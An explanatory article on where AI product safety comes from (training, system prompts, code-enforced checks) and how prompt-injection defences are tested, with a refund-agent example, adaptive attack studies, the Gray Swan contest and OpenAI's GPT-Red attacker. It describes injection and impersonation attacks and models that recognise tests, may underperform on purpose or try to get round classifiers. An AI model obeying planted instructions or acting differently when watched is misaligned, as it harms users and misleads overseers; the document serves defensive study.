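# Safety Guarantees in AI Products: Training, System Prompts and Architectural Enforcement

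## Three places where an AI product's safety can come from

An AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, combines a language model with ordinary software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the "AI model" from the "AI system", which is the whole product, including its interface and any content filters. A product's safety can come from three places. The company that made the model may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, the company that built the product may have written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the software around the model may block certain actions whatever text the model produces.

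A vendor who calls a product safe may mean any of these, and each fails differently. It therefore helps to define "guarantee" strictly, as a stated safety property together with the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for it. "Our assistant is secure" is too vague to qualify. "The assistant cannot pay out more than $100 without a manager's approval, provided that every payment passes through this server" could qualify, with supporting evidence.

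### What reaches the model

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the text, and repeats. A customer's messages do not change the weights. The model's only other source of information is its context window, a limited amount of text that the surrounding software assembles anew for each call.

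The system prompt usually comes first in that text, and in it the developer sets out what the product is for and what it must not do. The conversation follows, along with anything the software has fetched, such as emails, web pages or database records. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) also includes the agent's memory, which consists of notes that the software saved from earlier tasks and now adds back to the text.

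A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives its inputs. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, argues that because the model can touch the outside world only through the program that carries out its requests, the controls belong in that program.

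The context window has no such checkpoint. Developers write a conversation as a list of messages labeled system, user or assistant, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that the library converts the list into this sequence, often with special tokens marking where one speaker stops and another starts. Training teaches the model to respond to these markers, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the messages.

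Engineers have removed the same weakness from older technologies. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands in SQL, the database query language, into web forms. Programmers solved it with queries that fix the command in advance and treat whatever the visitor types as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role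 Confusion* by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) support his argument. They found that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label.

### The refund agent and its attackers

An online shop might have a customer-support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies, and can call a refund tool. The shop's one rule is that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. Real designs are similar. For example, Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, published a working support-and-refund agent and tested it against a customer who demands $10,000 for a $149 order.

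An agent can break the rule without being attacked. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes an agent that offers a refund it should not because of a misunderstanding or an ambiguous request. If the customer talks the agent into a $400 refund, the user is the attacker and the attack is a jailbreak. If someone else hides instructions in a document that an honest customer forwards, and those instructions redirect the agent, the attack is a prompt injection, and the customer may be among the victims. In *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, a Microsoft article, Ho makes the same distinction between a user who coaxes a customer-service tool into offensive output and a hidden prompt that gets an email assistant to reveal confidential data.

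Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people kept saying it when they meant jailbreaking, while Microsoft (2025) speaks of direct and indirect prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections. A buyer can ignore the labels and ask who the attacker is, because that determines what the attacker can do. A customer sees every reply and can try again, whereas someone who plants text in a document usually sees no reply and cannot choose when the agent will process it.

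### One rule, three implementations

Suppose first that the shop relies on training. Someone collects thousands of example emails in which the right response to a large claim is to hold the refund and ask a manager, and training adjusts the weights until the model nearly always responds that way. The rule is then spread across the weights, and the file contains no line stating the $100 limit that anyone could check. Only someone who can train the model can change the rule. That includes the developer, the shop if the developer sells further training on a client's own examples, and anybody if the weights are public. Raising the limit to $150 takes another round of training and testing.

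A model's maker can train it to have a general disposition called an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions for cases where they conflict. OpenAI calls its version the Chain of Command, and it covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) objects that the model's makers set this ranking during training, although the application's designers are the ones who know how far to trust each piece of text.

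Trained behaviour can fail on a single email that falls outside what the examples taught, even one that doesn't look like an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Recognising instructions hidden in data does not help here, because the email relies on a factual claim, and nothing in the context window shows whether it is true. A model that accepts such claims will give refunds to people who lie about having approval, while one that rejects them all will refuse people who have it.

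The second implementation is a sentence in the system prompt. The rule is stored in the product's configuration, and the software copies it into the context window on every call. Anyone with permission to edit the prompt can change the rule in a minute, which is convenient but also risky, since a colleague who rewrites the prompt to make the replies friendlier may weaken the rule without noticing. Saboo and Dong call system prompts "soft constraints" and warn that they can behave unpredictably when the developer updates the model. The rule fails whenever the model gives other text more weight, so its strength still depends on how well training has disposed the model to follow it.

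OpenAI's guide takes a similar position, though it sounds more hopeful. It recommends a well-documented policy with clear examples as the best way to prevent things like the unwanted refund, but that advice is about misunderstandings, which better wording does prevent. The guide warns that agents facing attackers can still "make mistakes or be tricked". It also warns that developer messages outrank user messages, so if the shop's developer pastes a customer's text into the developer message, that text gets the highest rank available.

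The third implementation enforces the rule in the payment software, without involving the model. When the agent calls the refund tool with an amount over $100, the software looks for an approval record for that order and refuses to pay if there is none. Only a manager can create that record, through the manager's own login. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a similar rule in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. The rule lets a user named John process refunds under $500, and the software denies any request that no rule permits. The rule is stored in a policy engine, a separate service that checks each tool call. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can define such rules without changing the agent's code.

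A persuasive email can't make the check fail, but it can still fail in other ways. Someone may write the rule wrongly, and AWS's example has a small error of this kind. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below $500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. Payments may also reach the bank without going through the check, and AWS claims enforcement only for traffic that passes through its gateway.

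A subtler problem is that the check may rely on facts the model supplies. AWS distinguishes between a customer's tier, which comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, and details such as the order quantity, which the model fills in. If the shop's check accepted a field in the tool call saying that a manager had approved, it would again depend on the model's output, and the rule would be no stronger than an instruction in the prompt. In the talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler, a security tester at the consultancy NCC Group, accordingly advises developers to keep the authorisation mechanism entirely out of the context window.

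The rule may also be correct but too narrow. Three $90 refunds can add up to $270 without any of them breaking the per-refund limit. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar alone cannot prevent this because it examines one request at a time, which makes its answers repeatable and easy to audit but means it cannot describe sequences of actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents an extension that can keep a running total under a threshold. The extension counts actions within one session, so to catch a customer who writes again next week, a shop would need to keep the total for each order in its payment records.

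### Classifiers and code-enforced rules

The payment check is one kind of architectural enforcement, meaning any control that runs outside the model. The other kind is a classifier, a second trained model, usually a smaller one, that scores incoming emails or outgoing replies and blocks any that score too high. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques and keeps updating.

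A classifier stores its rule in weights, as a trained model does, and it both lets some attacks through and blocks some honest customers. Its owner can move the threshold to get fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, but cannot eliminate both that way. In the shop, the classifier might flag a threatening or oddly worded email, but it cannot detect whether a manager approved the refund, because that information is not in the email.

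Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack will fail even when the system contains a language model. It counts both system prompts and classifiers as probabilistic. Díaz and colleagues make the same division for Google's agents. They treat policy engines as deterministic, giving the example of a rule that blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. They place adversarial training and classifiers in the other group, which "cannot provide absolute guarantees".

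They want both because fixed rules have a weakness. Sending an email just after opening a document may be what the user asked for or it may be a leak, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the two. The refund limit avoids this problem because it depends on an amount and a record, which software can look up.

A fixed rule, though, guarantees only what it tests. Saboo and Dong's gateway contains a cap on refunds and a list of phrases typical of jailbreaks. Both are ordinary code and give the same answer every time. The cap limits how much money can be refunded, but the list blocks only the phrases on it, and David C warns against relying on such lists because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. When a vendor describes a control as deterministic, it is useful to ask exactly what it guarantees.

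### Three strengths of claim

Vendors' safety claims come in three strengths, and it is common to hear the weakest in the tone of the strongest.

The weakest guarantee is that testers saw few or no failures on the inputs they tried. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that failed against under 1% of a fixed set of attacks. When they used an automated loop that repeatedly changed the context of the request, such as who seemed to be asking and on what authority, the attack success rate rose to 96.7%. The low figure was accurate for the fixed set, but it was a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who adjusts.

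A stronger claim puts a bound on the failure rate. If the shop samples 1,000 emails independently from its normal traffic and finds no wrong refunds, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At 10,000 emails a day, that still allows up to about 30 wrong refunds daily. The bound also covers only emails drawn the same way as the sample, and an attacker has no reason to write emails like those.

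The strongest safety claim is that a property holds for every input. The payment check supports such a claim because the software pays only if the amount in the model's tool call is at most $100 or the records contain a manager's approval for that order. Every payment therefore meets this condition, whatever is in the context window. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, so it still holds after a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a change of model. It does require correct code, no other route to the money, and approval records that the agent cannot write. AWS can check part of this mathematically by turning Cedar rules into formulas and searching them for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything.

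This claim is strong, but it covers very little. The agent can still promise a customer $500 in writing, reveal another customer's address, or give $90 to everyone who asks. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of the people the system serves. A payment check that lets a shop lose its margin to $90 refunds passes verification but fails validation.

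## How safety claims are tested and what a score means

The shop's $100 rule can depend on training, a sentence in the system prompt or the payment software, and each requires a different test.

### A test for each source of safety

Testers can't find a trained rule by reading a model's weights, so they have to run the model and observe what it does. Running it on ordinary emails shows how often it makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Testing it against attacks requires red-teaming, in which someone plays the attacker. The most informative red-teaming is adaptive, meaning that the red-teamer examines why an attack failed and changes it. Classifiers are also trained models, so they need the same tests.

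A system prompt needs two further tests. In a conflict test, the tester leaves the refund rule in the prompt, supplies text that contradicts it, such as a customer's claim that the limit has changed, and counts how often the model follows the rule. The second test repeats the run with the rule deleted, because the model might have kept to the refund limit without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports that model's safety tests, includes comparisons of this sort. Across 120 simulated conversations about election misuse, the older Claude Opus 4.8 responded appropriately 90% of the time with no system prompt and 93% of the time with the prompt from Anthropic's own chat product. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 91% to 87% with the prompt. The margins of error were three or four points, so either change could be noise.

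An extraction test checks whether a user can get the model to reveal its system prompt. A leak is worst when the prompt contains a password or a trade secret, but any leak lets an attacker see the exact wording to argue against.

A programmer can read the payment check's rule and look for mistakes like the one in AWS's "$500 or less" example. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, can look for a route to the bank that avoids the check. An assume-compromise test treats the agent as already hijacked. The tester sends the payment software the tool calls an attacker would make and records which ones go through, which a short script can do without a model. If even one $400 refund goes out without an approval record, the check has a bug, which a programmer can fix before running the test again. If a model gives in to one malicious email in 500, there is no faulty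 line of code to correct, so the tester can only report a failure rate.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

That rate depends heavily on who is attacking. The easiest test to run replays a fixed list of known attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, does this by planting prewritten instructions in the output of the simulated tools it gives the agent.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In these attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. A language model or a person can do the proposing. Against most of the 12 defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

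Two of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart and ignore any instructions inside it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success against them was as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% under an automated search. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four classifiers let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

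MELON relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and flags any tool call that appears in both runs, since such a call probably came from the data. An attack search that used no knowledge of this design still succeeded 76% of the time, and the success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design.

None of these figures predicts how a working product would perform. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When attacking the classifiers, they also gave the search the classifier's confidence score after every try, which somebody planting a note in a customer's document would not have. The results do show that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian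 found in one email assistant, is common among published defences. This is partly because developers often build a defence using examples much like those in the fixed tests.

An adaptive test that finds no successful attack is better evidence, but it is still not proof. Such a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it, because a stronger attacker may still succeed. In their comparison on a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in an online contest with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

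Automated attacks have since improved relative to those written by people. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human-written attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that a group of cooperating AI agents could still find attacks that worked on the Gemini models tested. Developers also automate the search for attacks, for example with GPT-Red, an attacker model that plays against the defending model to make it more resistant.

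The meaning of an "adaptive" test depends on what the attacker adapted to. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a coding agent using Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that had practised on the test scenarios against earlier models. This is a much harder test than an old list of attacks, but Shade had not had the chance to learn Opus 5's particular weaknesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, notes that Shade trained against Claude models, so comparisons between different companies' models need caution. A model might do well partly because Shade had never practised on anything like it.

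### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public record of people attacking agents comes from a contest that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks and attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

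Each of the 41 scenarios began with an ordinary task in progress, such as checking a mailbox or reviewing code. The participant could write into one slot in the material the agent was about to read, for example the body of an email, and the agent then took a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within one turn. That seems right for attackers of similar skill, but the later success of automated attackers suggests that the bound doesn't hold for all attackers.

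The attack success rate ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply left no sign of it in only about half of those. The shop would lose its $400 whether or not the agent mentioned the action afterwards, so 16% is the relevant number for the shop.

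The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% over the whole contest. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

Another measure is the number of scenarios that anyone broke. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, even though only one attempt in 200 worked. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The per-attempt rate is a rough guide to how much work an attack takes, while the scenario count is closer to a measure of whether any attack can succeed.

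Gray Swan then turned the contest into a benchmark by saving 2,679 successful attacks and replaying them against every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These rates are higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

Scores also depend on which models' failures make up the list. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the list came from the weaker models, which makes the strong ones look safer. The list also has the usual drawback of being fixed, although Gray Swan keeps most of the attack texts private and plans to run new rounds.

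Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a successor to this benchmark, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan and its partners had found to work across several models. The successor replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had scored so close to perfect that it could no longer separate one release from the next. On the new benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

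### What zero failures can show

Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks and none of them works. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. When p is 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a defence that fails one time in a hundred would still pass this test about one time in twenty. Testers usually report such a result as 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. This bound is one-sided because only the upper limit matters here.

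Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer for any large test. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The upper limit on the attack success rate depends on what counts as a trial, which is hard to decide. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. It switched on its strongest safeguards, a setting called auto mode that screens what the model reads and blocks dangerous tool calls. No attack worked. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials gives an upper limit of about 0.23%. But attempts at the same scenario resemble each other far more than attempts at different ones, so the cautious count is 129 trials, which gives 2.3%. This second figure bounds the share of scenarios that an attacker could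 break within ten attempts. Both limits apply only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

Readers can't calculate a bound on a model's failure rate without knowing the number of trials. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra left out even the number of test items for a benchmark on false statements.

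### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, with p at 0.2% and k at 15, the formula gives 3.0%. Anthropic measured 2.0%. The same gap appears for other models on the benchmark:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts if independent | 15 attempts as measured |
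|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding cannot account for all of it. The 0.2% could be rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%, but even 0.15% would give 2.2%.

The more likely explanation is that the scenarios differ. If 27 of the 28 were completely safe and the last gave way to 5.6% of attempts, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the attacker would break the weak scenario about 58% of the time and the others never, for an average of 2.1%, close to what Anthropic measured. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but any unevenness makes the average over repeated attempts lower than it would be if all the scenarios were equally vulnerable, because more of the successes fall in scenarios the attacker has already broken.

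A measured figure lower than the formula predicts is less reassuring than it sounds, because some scenarios are probably much weaker than the average and a shop runs only a few of them. If its refund desk resembled the weak scenario in the example, someone who sent 50 emails would get through at least once about 94% of the time.

The Shade results for coding agents look very different depending on whether successful attacks are counted per attempt or per scenario. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, with Opus 5 using extended reasoning and no additional safeguards. Of the 8,000 attempts, 0.56% succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios were breached at least once. If every attempt had independently had the same 0.56% chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have been breached. A vendor could truthfully quote either 0.56% or 13 out of 40, which would give a buyer very different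 impressions.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the product. Anthropic notes that its tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, since repeated attempts in real life raise the chance of detection. The shop could lock an account after a few suspicious messages. Attempts made through planted text are harder to limit. As Anthropic also notes, one malicious instruction on a public webpage can affect every agent that reads the page, so a thousand agents reading it amount to a thousand attempts with no further work by the attacker.

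With the same 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards but reached competitors' models through public services that may have had some, which if anything favoured the competitors. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 looks real. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, took the figures as evidence of much better blocking in specific cases, but maintained that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible.

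### Judges, instructions and model versions

When a test involves hundreds of thousands of attacks, another language model often judges whether each one worked. If the true success rate is very low, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real successes. For example, if 0.2% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly marks 1% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.2%, six times the true rate. If the judge instead missed half of the real successes and made no other mistakes, the measured rate would be half the true rate.

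Adaptive attacks make this worse, because a program that searches for a high score may find outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes, without getting past the model's safeguards. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. With agents, it is often better to have ordinary code check whether the harmful tool call took place. Gray Swan did this for the actions in its contest and used a language model mainly to grade concealment, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a pass mark of 7. Dziemian and colleagues say they based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

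The instructions given to red-teamers also affect the score. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, while those that defined the harm were associated with lower ones. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both did better than those in between. Human red-teamers might respond differently from the automated attacker. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a red-teaming result without seeing the instructions.

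A score also applies to one version of a model in one configuration, so it would be unwise to assume it holds for a successor, a related model or a different setting. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.93% of attempts and against the more capable Mythos 5 in 29.7%. Extended reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17% to 7% when the model worked as a coding agent, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

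All the models in the Gray Swan contest have newer successors, and outsiders can rarely repeat an old test on a new release. Kurakin and colleagues say that most teams keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the test on it unless its weights are public.

A newer product may still use older models to answer some requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests blocked by Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. A buyer of Fable 5.2 may therefore need the safety scores of all three models.

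### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to say whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, the study measured their ability to recognize tests, not whether a model considers the question unprompted or then acts differently.

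The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found in September 2025 that the model called out the evaluators or refused to continue in about 13% of test conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which recognising the test raised the refusal rate of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

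These experiments concern misbehaviour and refusals. A model that suspects a test would plausibly also be warier of planted instructions, which would inflate prompt injection scores, but this is a conjecture. Suspecting a test can also lower a model's scores. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse when it works out that a simulation has no real consequences, or may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills.

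The latest models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests were unimpressive because it was holding back, though he offers this only as his best reading of the data.

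A model may notice that it is being tested and not say so, so how often it voices suspicion is limited evidence of how often it notices. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo warned the model could have been less aware, or its awareness could have become harder to see. Opus 5 also voiced suspicion less often than its recent predecessors, and Anthropic says it does not know why. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions one outside evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

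This problem affects conflict tests of a system prompt, where a model still produces the answers, but not tests of the payment check. The check receives an amount and looks up a record the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Monitoring real use is a partial remedy. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Opus 5 before release and found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. But monitoring finds only what the monitor can detect, and staff are unlikely to attack the model as an outsider would. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be weighed alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

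## Experiments on safety built in by training

A developer builds safety into a model's weights by rewarding some responses during training and penalising others. How the developer chooses those responses largely determines which attacks the model will resist.

### Preferences, principles and attacks

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. A pretrained model can continue a phishing email as well as it can a refund policy, and pretraining does not favor the refund policy. Refusals come mostly from a later stage called post-training.

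Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, which are good responses written by people or other models, such as the example emails in which the shop holds a large refund and asks a manager.

Judging two responses is easier than writing a good one, so developers also use human-preference training, in which a rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Anthropic recruits crowd workers for this. A second model, the reward model, learns from the raters' choices to give each response a score, r. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give 50% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that it writes more responses like those that scored well.

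The reward model has to extrapolate from the comparisons it was trained on, so its score for a reply to a forged approval is unreliable if no rater ever judged such a reply. Training also passes on raters' preferences, so raters who like agreeable replies will produce a model that tends to agree with customers.

Training on written principles replaces many of these human judgements with a document. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts a response, critiques the draft based on a stated principle, and revises it. Anthropic first trains the model on the revisions. Next, a model picks which of two responses fits the principles better, and those picks train the reward model in place of human ones. Anthropic still post-trains Opus 5 toward the values in a published constitution. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and trains its models on many varied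 examples of the document's principles applied to real situations.

Outsiders can read the published principles to learn what the developer wanted, but not whether training achieved it, because the principles are a target for training and no software checks the model's answers against them.

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training and rewards the model for resisting them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that collections of attacks written by people or by ordinary models are too small for this, because a model soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to other kinds of attack. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, is meant to supply new attacks as the defending models learn to resist the old ones.

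### How GPT-Red and its opponents train each other

GPT-Red learns by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which two sides train against each other. Each round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a task, such as an agent answering a question from someone's email, and one of several defending models to carry it out.
2. It picks one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of a single email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace.
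3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did, and revises the draft. It can repeat this a limited number of times before it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward if its goal came about, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
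6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward depends on finishing the task, so it cannot score well by refusing everything. The attacker controls only one tool result or a few unimportant files, much like someone who plants text in a document that a customer forwards to the shop.

In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later. Defenders trained this way learned faster and became more resistant than defenders trained against an attacker that never changed.

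Training the attacker against a single defender worked badly because the attacker settled on a narrow style that happened to beat that defender. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weak points.

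The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the two models did not improve side by side. Earlier attackers had helped train earlier models, a practice that began with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

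According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan contest, against 13% for the human contestants. OpenAI also set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

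### GPT-5.6 on two companies' tests

Wallace and colleagues made their tests harder than GPT-5.6's training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets and the whole area of coding agents out of the injection training. After training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set.

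They also ran a new exercise modelled on the Gray Swan contest, in which GPT-Red could try its attacks on the target before submitting them. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. When they replayed the human attacks saved from the original contest, none worked, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, looks much worse in Anthropic's run of the newer Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts. Most of the gap comes from the number of attempts. The single-attempt rate was 3.1%, close to OpenAI's figure, even though the attacks came from different sources.

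GPT-5.5, the previous model, scored 20.8% on the same benchmark, so GPT-5.6 did almost no better despite being trained on attacks from the full GPT-Red. In OpenAI's exercise, by contrast, each new model was clearly more resistant than the one before. The simplest explanation is that training against GPT-Red mostly taught GPT-5.6 to resist similar attacks, and helped much less against attacks people wrote for scenarios it had not encountered.

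There are other possible explanations. GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so its score may reflect some of the benefit. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic ran the comparison, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public services may have differed between the two models.

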